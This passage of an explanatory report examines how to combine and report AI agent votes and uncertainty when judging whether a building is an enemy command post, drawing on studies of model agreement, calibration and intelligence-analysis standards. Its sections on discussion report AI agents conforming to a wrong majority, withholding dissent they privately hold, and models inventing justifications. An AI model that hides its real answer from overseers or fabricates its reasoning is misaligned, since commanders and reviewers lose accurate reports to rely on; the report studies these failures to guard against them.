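Liu's results are much more favourable to treating agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. Four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) worked on the same problems without seeing one another's work. On a set of 500 maths problems, all four gave the same answer 85 per cent of the time, and that answer was right in 99.5 per cent of those cases.

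Agreement also worked well for picking the right answer from a list. Liu took 12 attempts by Qwen at each of 30 hard competition problems. Qwen's most common answer was right on 36.7 per cent of the problems. The attempt that the panel of different models supported was right on 56.7 per cent, the highest score possible, because Qwen never solved the other problems. On all seven sets of questions, the panel's choice was right more often than Qwen's most common answer or the attempt that Qwen itself scored highest. On four of the sets, Liu also tried programs that other developers had trained to mark answers, and the panel beat or matched all of them without being given any correct answers.

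Liu's models were no more independent than Kohli's. The error correlation between models from different families averaged 0.47, compared with 0.52 within one family and 0.68 between repeated runs of one model. The results differed largely because of the type of question. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that err usually give different answers, and only the right one gathers many votes. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the models that err vote for it.

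The same five agents, with an accuracy of 80 per cent and a correlation of 0.4, could instead answer an open question. In this example, a wrong agent gives one particular shared wrong answer half the time and an answer of its own otherwise. All five are wrong with a probability of 0.039, so they all give the shared wrong answer with a probability of 0.039 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0012. A unanimous answer is therefore right 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the yes-or-no question.

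Staff could use this by asking each agent what a building is for instead of whether it is a command post. Five agents that each answer "command post" without having seen the phrase in the question would be better evidence than five that say yes. Chen's results suggest that agents will be wrong more often on the open question, but that their disagreement is more likely to reveal the errors. The method works less well against deliberate deception, because a good decoy leads every agent to the same wrong answer.

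Liu found the same limit with science questions. On 198 graduate-level questions, the panel of four models was unanimous only 13 per cent of the time and was right in 77 per cent of those cases. Six unanimous answers were marked wrong. The marking was at fault in two of these, but in the other four the models had followed a shared habit, such as reporting an energy per mole instead of per gram. On a broad test with ten options per question, unanimous answers were right only 70 per cent of the time.

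Liu also compared panels of different models with panels made up of repeated runs of one model. On the competition problems, the panels of different models were 12 to 17 points more accurate, but agreement among the repeated runs was a better guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher. Liu calls this better calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination.

Chen's own evidence supports a mixed panel when the models are of similar quality. In that case, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. An armed force with several equally good models should therefore prefer using different models to running one repeatedly. If one model is clearly better than the others, the force may do best to use that model's answer and treat disagreement as a reason to recheck the case. Liu also notes that voting does not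 beat the strongest model when the models are very unequal. However, identifying the strongest model requires cases with known answers.

### Turning a vote share into a probability

A developer can recalibrate a vote share like any other score, by replacing it with the hit rate at each level of agreement. In an invented test on 400 buildings, half of them command posts, five agents might produce these results:

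| Vote | Buildings | Majority right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 243 | 227 | 93% |
| Four to one | 87 | 65 | 75% |
| Three to two | 70 | 41 | 59% |

Once a check on other buildings has confirmed the 75 per cent figure, the screen should show it beside a vote of four to one. The developer does not need to know why the agents make errors together, because the hit rates already include the effect of those shared errors.

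In this test the raw vote shares of 100, 80 and 60 per cent are close to the hit rates only by coincidence. If the agents were independent and had the same accuracy, the majority in a four-to-one split would be right 98.5 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent would be much too low an estimate. If they had the same correlation but an accuracy of only 60 per cent, that majority would be right 59 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent would be much too high.

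In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) compared vote shares with correct answers in 39 collections of human judgements. The shares were usually too low, with an average calibration error of 12 percentage points. Methods that also estimate each voter's reliability tended to give probabilities that were too high. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the error of the raw vote share was 17 points for a human crowd but only 1.5 for a crowd of language models. Correlated errors may explain the difference, since they pull the hit rate down towards the vote share, as in the invented test. If so, a developer who concluded from the 1.5 that vote shares from language models are calibrated would be relying on two faults, low vote shares and correlated errors, that happened to cancel out.

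Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, tested panels of language models on five sets of questions, in arrangements that included separate voting and several forms of discussion. The vote share had an average calibration error of 18 points when used directly as a probability. Standard corrections fitted to cases with known answers cut this to between 7 and 8 points. The AUROC stayed at about 0.72, as is usual with recalibration.

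A developer can try to improve discrimination by using more than the number of models that agree. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes a program that learns to estimate the probability that an answer is right from the pattern of agreement and disagreement. Such a program could learn that agreement between two particular models means little because they usually err together. It needs more cases than a three-row table because it has more to estimate.

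All these methods need many cases with known answers, and few armed forces know the true use of enough buildings. Kohli's hit rate of 90.9 per cent comes from 319 unanimous items, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough to predict how a panel will behave in a new subject. Measuring how often all the models fail together takes more cases, because such failures are rare. In one of Chen's tests, none of the 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered wrongly by all 52 models, but that result is compatible with a true joint-failure rate of almost 3 per cent.

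The test cases also have to resemble those the panel will vote on, including in how common command posts are. Replacing one model with a newer version, or letting the agents read one another's answers before they vote, can change both the accuracy and the correlation, so the developer has to run the test again after either change.

The sources behind the votes matter as much as the models. If five agents usually work from five kinds of intelligence, their record does not apply when four of them have only the same image. Assessing the vote on the example building requires a record of past votes in which four agents relied on the same image and a fifth had a newer report. An armed force might have only a handful of those cases, which is too few to support displaying a number on the screen.

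## Dissent and what discussion does to it

Even without a record of similar votes, the staff can ask why the fifth agent disagrees. Dissent is an answer that departs from the majority, together with the reasons for it. It can arise in at least four ways:

| Cause | What it could be for the example building | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The fifth agent misread a date | Run it again on the same data |
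| A different source | It has a report that the other four lack | Compare the agents' sources |
| A different specialism | It recognises the antennas as a television relay | Look up its record on similar images |
| A different reading of the question | It assessed whether a strike would be safe, while the others assessed what the building is | Have each agent write out the claim it assessed |

A four-to-one vote can go with very different chances of a command post, depending on why the fifth agent objected. Suppose the satellite image alone gives an 80 per cent chance that the building is a command post. The figure stays at 80 if the objection is a random error that disappears in a rerun. It also stays at 80 if the fifth agent answered a different question, because nobody has disputed the building's use, though the families remain a reason not to strike. A specialist's objection could lower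 the figure a lot. If, in past cases where the specialist said no and the other agents said yes, only a quarter of the buildings proved to be command posts, the chance is 25 per cent. If the fifth agent has its own source, the chance depends on how strong that source is.

Labelling an agent a specialist is not enough to make it one. Huang and colleagues built 20 agents from four models and five prompting styles, such as making a plan first or recalling a similar problem. The error correlation between two agents was about 0.10 higher if they came from the same model family, but less than 0.01 higher if they shared a prompting style. These styles are different from professional specialisms, so agents with their own tools or training might differ more.

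### One image and one report

The likelihood ratios used earlier for scores and votes can also combine sources. Suppose the satellite image is four times as likely if the building is now a command post as if it is not, so it favours "command post" by 4 to 1. The newer report about families favours "not a command post" by 6 to 1. If the chance was even before either source arrived, then

odds = 1 × 4 × 1/6 = 0.67

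which is a probability of 0.67 / 1.67, or 40 per cent. The building is probably not a command post, although the agents voted four to one that it is.

The image enters the calculation once because all four agents looked at the same picture. Multiplying by 4 for each agent would count the same evidence four times and give odds of 4⁴ / 6, or about 43, which is a probability of 98 per cent, even though the evidence leaves the building's status in doubt.

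The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent given the building's true use, meaning that among buildings with the same use, a misleading image makes a misleading report neither more nor less likely. The assumption fails if the report's writer relied on the same image, or if both sources contain the same wrong coordinates.

The 6 to 1 ratio is also only an estimate. If the enemy often puts its headquarters in inhabited buildings, or spreads stories about families to protect them, the report is weaker evidence against a command post. At 1.5 to 1, the probability of a command post would be 73 per cent, and the families might still be in the building. The result also depends on the starting probability. If one building in ten is a command post, the original ratios give 7 per cent.

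### How often a lone dissenter is right

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three agents discuss 1,754 test questions. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. After two rounds of discussion they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 per cent. The share ranged from 14 per cent on a test of pronoun reference to 47 per cent on a test of common sense, so a two-to-one split was much weaker evidence for the majority's answer on some tasks than on others. All three agents were given the same question, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a dissenter is right when it has a newer report than the others.

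He and colleagues then compared ways of deciding when to side with the dissenter. Always doing so would have corrected 175 answers and made 511 correct ones wrong. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, read the full discussions and made 70 right reversals and 94 wrong ones, which was worse than keeping the majority's answer every time. A small statistical program trained on features of the discussions made 39 right reversals and nine wrong ones. It relied most on how much the other agents had supported each side's reasoning.

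The program raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. That figure may be too high, because He and colleagues chose the program's threshold separately for each test, using the same cases they scored it on. An armed force would also need hundreds of past disagreements with known answers to train such a program. Having another language model settle the dispute requires no such record, but in this experiment it did more harm than good.

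### When the dissenter gives way

If the five agents exchange answers before the commander sees them, the fifth may switch to the majority's answer. The screen would then show all five agreeing, but the image and the report would still give a probability of 40 per cent.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) measured how easily this happens in four models. An agent first completed a factual statement alone, such as one naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and a moderator asked the agent again. Of the agents that were right at first, 8, 25, 39 or 90 per cent switched to the peers' answer, depending on the model. With only one peer, at most 10 per cent switched.

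A model has to work out an intermediate fact, Spain, that nobody in the conversation has written down before it can name the right capital. Ni and Zou looked for such facts with a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words it is close to producing. They compared how often the right intermediate fact and an unrelated one ranked among the top 100 candidates. Among agents that had switched to the majority's answer, the right fact ranked there more often by 85, 24 and 22 percentage points in three of the models. The gap was only 3 points in the model that switched most often, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer from it. Many of these agents still represented the premise behind their first answer while stating the majority's.

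Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it. When copies of each model discussed questions freely, votes read from their internal activity after the first exchange were no more accurate than their stated votes. All four models were fairly small, and the researchers used only facts that each model already knew.

AI agents also change their answers without social pressure. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 exam questions and studied the 1,040 on which the agents disagreed and for which full records existed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other answers, the agents changed their own 37 per cent of the time. The figure was 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. Of the answers the GPT-4o agents kept, 29 per cent changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw what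 the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

A lone correct agent had little influence. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. With one correct peer, the agent ended up right 14 per cent of the time. This rose to 61 per cent with two correct peers and 89 per cent with three. Even if its report is true, the fifth agent in the example is in the weakest of these positions, that of a single correct peer.

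### More agreement and less accuracy

Discussion can also make a group look more certain than it should. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran ten copies of one model through three rounds, in which each copy either read the others' answers and reasons or revised its own work alone. With Qwen2.5-7B on hard exam questions, an average of 90.1 per cent of the copies gave the most common answer after discussion, compared with 81.7 per cent after working alone. But the group's answer was right only 60.7 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 66.7 per cent after working alone. A screen that displayed the vote share as confidence would have overstated the group's accuracy by about 29 percentage points after discussion and 15 after working alone.

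The copies' stated confidence averaged over 93 per cent either way. Discussion reduced the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers from 4.2 points to 1.4, so stated confidence became even less useful for telling them apart. The gap on these exam questions also shrank for the two other models tested.

The loss of accuracy was less consistent. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, Qwen's accuracy was 61.7 per cent with discussion and 60.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents using one of the other models agreed less after discussing maths problems and did far worse. The main tests used small models, but in a check with a larger version of Qwen, the agents followed the majority even more often.

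Huang and colleagues show that the effect depends on how the agents communicate. In a debate, every agent saw the others' first answers and could revise its own. In a chain, the agents answered in turn, each seeing all the earlier answers. Without communication, the average error correlation between two agents from different families was about 0.35. Debate raised it by 0.12 and the chain by 0.18.

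The average gap between vote share and accuracy was 18.0 points without communication, 14.6 after a debate and 19.5 after a chain. Debate narrowed the gap because the vote share among agents that haven't communicated is often lower than their accuracy, especially on maths problems, where the wrong answers differ from one another. The chain did the most damage on questions about popular misconceptions, where nearly a third of the agents that had been right alone became wrong. The chance that a four-to-one majority is right can therefore depend on how the agents communicated.

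### Evidence that never reaches the group

In most of these experiments, all the agents had the same information. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, split the clues among the agents, who had to pool them because no single clue settled the answer. This setup is closer to the building example, where one agent has the report and four have the image.

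They describe the outcome with three rates. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent whose own answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate, a, is how often such an agent's private answer changes too. The net correction rate, γ, is how often visible dissent moves agents from wrong to right, minus how often it moves them from right to wrong. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the share of agents that are privately right by

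1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows if this number is above 1, which requires c to be below the critical rate

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate is 0.55. At a withholding rate of 0.4, the minority grows by 16 per cent a round (1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16). At 0.7 it shrinks by 17 per cent a round and eventually disappears. The formula describes large groups choosing between two answers, so it is only a rough guide for five agents.

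To estimate the rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer twice, once for the group and once in a separate query, where they told it no one would see the answer. Across nine models, discussion helped less the further the withholding rate rose above the critical rate. This pattern held on three of four sets of tasks and was unclear on the fourth. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced agents always to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared.

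Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often, but this did not make them better at discussion. They were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well as publicly, and the evidence they shared mostly supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive clues with the group more often and gained more from discussion. Models that normally use reasoning also gained more from discussion when the researchers switched it off.

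Agents withheld private clues least often on tasks where each clue ruled out one of the options, and most often where a clue was weak compared with the information everyone shared. A report that families have moved into a building does not rule out a command post there, so an agent may well leave it out.

### When discussion corrects errors

Discussion often helps. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, debate raised the average accuracy of individual agents on all five sets of questions, by 3 to 7 points. On school maths problems, 55 per cent of the agents that were wrong alone became right, and only 6 per cent of those that were right became wrong. A wrong judgement about a disguised building may be harder to recognise than a mistake in arithmetic, which is easy to see once another agent points it out.

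Gains by individual agents do not always improve the group's answer. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the majority was right on 76.2 per cent of all questions before any exchange and on 77.4 per cent after the agents had read one another's reasons. But it was also right on 77.4 per cent when the agents reconsidered alone, which required far less computing.

The strongest case for discussion comes from agents that look for the exact point on which they differ. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model judge questions on which two capable models disagreed and one of them was right. The judge was right 49.2 per cent of the time when each capable model had to defend its first answer to the end, and 62.1 per cent when the two could change their answers and had to identify the disputed premise or step. When the judge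 read two separate opinions, with no exchange between the models, it was right 57.0 per cent of the time.

Discussion can also lead the models to agree on a wrong answer. The two models almost always ended in agreement, and in the trials where Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted that agreement in 605 of 607 cases. With one pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge was right only about 60 per cent of the time, so around four in ten of the agreements must have been wrong. In each of those cases, one model had started with the right answer and switched to the wrong one. For this pair, the judge did slightly better on average when given two separate opinions than when given the discussion.

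Discussion is therefore most promising when the agents have different evidence, share it, and are free to revise their answers. In the building example, the agents already have different evidence, and the staff can help them share it by circulating the report itself instead of the vote.

If discussion worked perfectly, all five agents would read both sources, weigh them correctly and put the chance of a command post at 40 per cent. Even then, if asked for a yes or no, all five would vote "no", and they would be wrong about 40 in every 100 such buildings.

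### Keeping a record of the first answers

The simplest protection is to store each agent's answer before any discussion. The experiment by He and colleagues included this step. The agents first answered alone, and in each later round they had to state whether they had changed their answer and why. With such a record, the staff can still see the original four-to-one vote after it has become five to none.

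Developers can also use the first answers. Huang and colleagues trained a program to estimate the probability that a panel is right by comparing its votes after communication with the same agents' separate votes. The program's average calibration error was 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the best simple correction of the vote share, and its AUROC was 0.84 instead of 0.73. Most of the AUROC gain came from other information about the panel, such as which agents tended to fail together. Adding the separate votes raised AUROC by less than 0.01.

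The staff should keep each later change visible, along with what the agent had seen just before it. An agent that switches after reading a new report may be responding to new evidence about the building, but one that has seen only a vote count cannot be. Many answers change when an agent merely reconsiders, so the staff can also have a copy of the agent reconsider alone, as Hao and colleagues did, and compare the results.

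Whether agents should see their earlier answers depends on the model, so a developer has to test this on the model in use. When Ni and Zou hid an agent's first answer from it, the share that switched to the majority rose from 8 to 89 per cent in one model but fell from 90 to 71 per cent in another.

The record should also name the source behind each answer and its date, since the 40 per cent figure cannot be calculated without them. Having the software log which documents each agent opened is safer than relying on the agent's own account, because language models can produce made-up justifications.

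### Assigned devil's advocates

An armed force could guarantee dissent by telling one agent to argue against every recommendation. That agent would object whether or not the building was a command post, so its objection would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would not change the probability that the building was one. If the fifth agent in the example had been a devil's advocate with no source of its own, the vote would in effect have been four to none, with all four votes based on one image.

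Experiments give some reasons for caution about forced disagreement. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, models made to hold their positions did worse than models that could revise them or that had no exchange at all. Each model defended an answer it had reached itself, so the study did not directly test devil's advocates. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that adversarial roles could lead a group to attack and discard correct reasoning, but they call this speculative.

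An agent that dissents because it was told to can also look as if it has good reasons. He and colleagues told one of their agents to act as a rigorous auditor and resist conformity. It was the lone dissenter in six of the nine cases where their program wrongly sided with the minority. Nine cases is a small sample, and the agent also ran on a different model from the other two, so its instructions may not explain the result.

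A devil's advocate is more useful as a searcher than as a voter. The staff could tell it to look for recent signs of civilians in the building and judge it by what it finds. The report about the families is evidence no matter which agent finds it. But the staff should allow for how it was found, because an agent that searches hard enough can find some reason to doubt almost any building. The 6 to 1 ratio would hold only if the same search would turn up such a report six times as often for other buildings as for real command posts. A search that finds nothing is also evidence if the agent had access to sources that would probably have mentioned the families.

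## What an uncertainty report should say

The staff now have a score, ten runs, five votes, an objection and two conflicting sources, and they have to tell the commander how likely the building is to be a command post. Intelligence analysts have had to report uncertain judgements for decades. Their main rule is to report how probable a claim is separately from how good the evidence for it is.

### Probability and analytic confidence

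Analytic confidence is an analyst's rating of the evidence behind an estimate. Suppose two buildings each have a 60 per cent chance of being in use as a command post this evening. For the first, three weeks of drone video show the enemy there on six evenings out of ten. For the second, the only evidence is an anonymous phone call. One more phone call could change the second estimate a great deal but would hardly change the first.

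The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American version of the rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI introduced the standards in 2007 and, according to its page *IC Analytic Standards*, reapproved them in June 2023. Analysts must state how likely something is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, but they may not put both in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that this is very likely a command post" would break the rule.

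ODNI also requires analysts to describe the age and quality of their sources, including possible deception, and to separate what the sources reported from what the analysts assumed. Analysts should assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement. They should tell readers about significant differences of judgement, for example between two agencies.

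Britain has a similar system, described in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets common standards for government analysts. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a short statement explaining where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

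Developers usually intend an AI system's confidence score as a probability, while an analyst's "high confidence" describes the evidence. The 2015 version of the directive tells analysts to keep likelihood and confidence apart, so an officer trained under it could read "confidence: 87%" as a sign of strong evidence, even if the system had only one old image. Senior officials have also mixed up the two. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) cites a remark by James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence who later signed that version, in which he described estimates of whether Osama bin Laden was living in a certain house as percentages of confidence.

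### Words or numbers

Both countries have analysts express probability in set phrases, each with its own range of percentages:

| US phrase | Range | British phrase | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
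| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Weighing the satellite image against the newer report gave a 40 per cent chance that the example building is a command post. An American analyst would call that "unlikely" and a British one "a realistic possibility". The American term also covers both 22 and 44 per cent, although the second is double the first.

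PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent could look too precise. The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976. By 2015 its guidance had ruled out percentages, as Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*.

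The best-known argument for stating probabilities as numbers comes from a memo to President Kennedy about the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts the episode. The military reviewers privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to the president only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the memo, expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". According to the paper, Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

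A published scale reduces such misunderstandings, especially if it defines phrases the way people already use them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from evidence about how readers interpret each phrase. Readers understood these better than the scales that US and British intelligence used at the time. PHIA says academic research informed its present ranges, and in its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* it expects analysts across government to use them.

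But even with a well-understood scale, an analyst can give only seven answers. Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that the agencies would accept a rule limiting analysts to seven numbers, although a list of seven phrases has much the same effect. They add that "remote", on an earlier US scale without percentages, could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. That difference matters a great deal when the word describes the chance that a strike will kill a family.

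Stating uncertainty in numbers or words does not make the underlying judgement accurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and those they called "almost certain" were true 68 per cent of the time. Randomly chosen officials who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Both were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time.

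Friedman's results come from quick survey answers, not finished intelligence assessments. He mentions a study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. His results are therefore better evidence about an officer's first reaction to a case than about a considered report.

The survey also showed that the wording of a question can raise an estimate. Half of one group estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. Staff may make the same error if the only question on a form is "Is this a command post?" Asking them to divide 100 per cent among "command post", "other military use" and "no military use" would make them consider the alternatives.

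### How numbers changed officials' choices

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the fear that numbers make weak evidence look scientific and so encourage rash action. Their participants were 407 students, mostly US officers, at two advanced military education programmes, and about 3,000 people online. In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some, chosen at random, saw the probabilities in words and the others saw percentages, with "likely" becoming 65 per cent and "very likely" 80 per cent. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

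Numbers either reduced support for acting or made little difference. Among online participants, average support fell by 0.45 points. Among 199 officials who read only an intermediate version of the hostage case, it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials read all three cases, and their support for acting fell by only 0.10 points overall, which could be due to chance. Their answers on the drone strike, the case closest to targeting, hardly differed between the two formats.

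Some of the added caution may have come from how the words were converted into numbers. In the hostage case, participants read either that the mission was "unlikely" to hurt civilians or that the chance of this was 35 per cent. An older review that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser use elsewhere in the paper found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16 per cent, so participants who saw the word may have imagined about half the risk. Numbers also let a reader combine probabilities. If there is a 65 per cent chance that the hostages are in the compound and, if so, an 80 per cent chance of rescuing them alive, the mission has a 52 per cent chance of success, which a reader could not work out from "likely" and "very likely".

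The second experiment partly supported the sceptics. The 208 officials and a second online group answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or the seven phrases. The researchers converted all the answers to the same seven levels before scoring them. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used words, or 6 to 11 per cent worse with other conversions. Their answers were also more extreme, on average 26 points from 50 per cent, compared with 19 for officials who used words. The format made no clear difference among the more accurate half of participants, so training might remove the problem.

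Numbers therefore seem safe for the person reading a report but riskier for the person estimating them. An AI system's report can reduce that risk by taking its figures from test results where they exist and labelling any figure that is only somebody's judgement.

### Ninety-five per cent, or a coin toss

In spring 2011, US intelligence was watching a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where bin Laden might have been living. Friedman and Zeckhauser summarise published accounts of a meeting that March. The CIA officer leading the search put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 per cent, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60. Most of the others said about 80 per cent, and some said 40 or even 30. President Obama reportedly complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". He concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

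Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a spread like this always implies a single figure. If one urn of 100 marbles has 40 red ones and another has 80, a player who cannot tell the urns apart has a 60 per cent chance of drawing a red marble. In the same way, if estimates of 40 and 80 per cent are equally credible, the probability to use for a decision that has to be made now is 60 per cent.

Treating all the advisers as equally credible and averaging their estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent gives 69 per cent, well above the president's 50 per cent. But the lowest estimate came from a "Red Team" instructed to question the evidence, so it deserved less weight. Leaving it out would raise the average to 78 per cent. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama had in effect given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

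Obama may have been leaning towards caution, as people often do when probabilities are unclear. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that caution belongs in the decision, where the commander weighs the possible outcomes, and should not alter the probability estimate. Suppose a staff officer worried about the families lowers the estimated chance of a command post from 40 to 30 per cent. A commander who then makes a separate allowance for the families counts the same worry twice.

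Averaging works only if everyone has the same evidence. That was roughly true of Abbottabad, where Morell said the advisers were "all looking at the same things". In a contrary example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, two analysts both start by thinking a war has a 5 per cent chance of breaking out. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the figure to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and raises it to 40. The average is 35 per cent, but an analyst who knew both facts would give a higher figure than either of them, and Bayes' rule puts it at 84 per cent if the facts are independent evidence.

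The five agents in the building example are in the same position. Starting from even odds, the four agents in the majority reach a probability of 80 per cent using only the image, and the fifth reaches 14 per cent using only the report. The average of the five estimates is 67 per cent, but combining the image and the report gives 40 per cent. The staff should therefore share the evidence before they combine any estimates.

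The advisers' confidence is a separate matter, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define the word. Their earlier article proposes replacing "low", "medium" and "high" with a statement of how far the estimate might move by a certain date. They call this its responsiveness. It has a direct use, because the president had to choose between acting and waiting for more intelligence. Three invented situations all start with a 70 per cent chance that bin Laden is in the compound:

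| Intelligence expected within a month | What the estimate might be by then |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60, 70 or 80%, each equally likely |
| Minor new information | 80% (75 chances in 100), 50% (20 in 100) or 0% (5 in 100) |
| Possibly decisive information | 100% (35 chances in 100), 70% (50 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) |

Waiting is most useful in the last situation and least useful in the first. In each one, the possible future estimates must average 70 per cent, because an analyst who expects the figure to rise should already have raised it.

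Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the president one probability and one statement of responsiveness. The analysts would have weighted their own estimates, since they knew one another's strengths and the president did not. A single figure would avoid the confusion of several competing ones, but on its own it would hide the reasons for the disagreement, which can help identify what to check next. A better report would give the single probability and explain the main disagreement in words. Bin Laden did turn out to be there, but one outcome cannot show whether 95, 69 or 50 per cent was the best estimate.

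### A report on the example building

A report on an AI recommendation needs both parts of the intelligence analysts' rule, the probability and the quality of the evidence. It could try to express the second as another number. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, attempted this for structured arguments that an AI system is safe. For a fragment with only seven parts, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each part to reach 95 per cent overall, and they doubted that anyone could justify such figures. It is more practical to give the commander the facts that determine how good the evidence is:

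1. the exact claim, and the time it refers to
2. its probability, and the test cases behind the figure
3. how closely this case resembles the test cases
4. the age of the sources, and how many are independent
5. how much the answer varied over repeated runs
6. how the agents voted before any discussion
7. the dissent, in its own words
8. what observation would change the estimate, and by how much

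The form should require every item, because models do not reliably report uncertainty unless asked. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on placing puzzle pieces according to a person's descriptions. The descriptions were often ambiguous, but the models asked for clarification on at most 17 per cent of turns. Automatically adding "I'm not sure" would not solve this, because the study found that badly targeted expressions of doubt can do more harm than good.

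For the example building, suppose the staff learn from the developer that the 0.87 refers only to the vehicles outside. The system has a test record for images like this one: 80 of 100 similar exercise buildings were command posts, in a test where half of all the buildings were. The commander could then receive either of these:

| Item | Bare score | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | | The building is in use as an enemy command post today. |
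| Probability | 87% | About 40%, assuming even odds beforehand. Image alone: 80%, from 100 exercise buildings. Effect of newer report: staff judgement. The 87% refers only to vehicles. |
| Similarity to tests | | Poor. Exercise buildings were rural and uninhabited. |
| Sources | | Two: satellite image, nine days old; informant's report, two days old, unconfirmed. |
| Repeated runs | | Nine of ten favoured the recommendation, without the informant's report. |
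| First votes | | Four to one. All four used the same image. |
| Dissent | | "Families have moved in. Nothing since the image shows military use." |
| What would change it | | Drone watch tonight: 70% if military visitors appear, 20% if none do. |

The report is under 150 words, including the item names. Its weakest point is the assumption of even odds, which the staff should replace as soon as they have a better figure.

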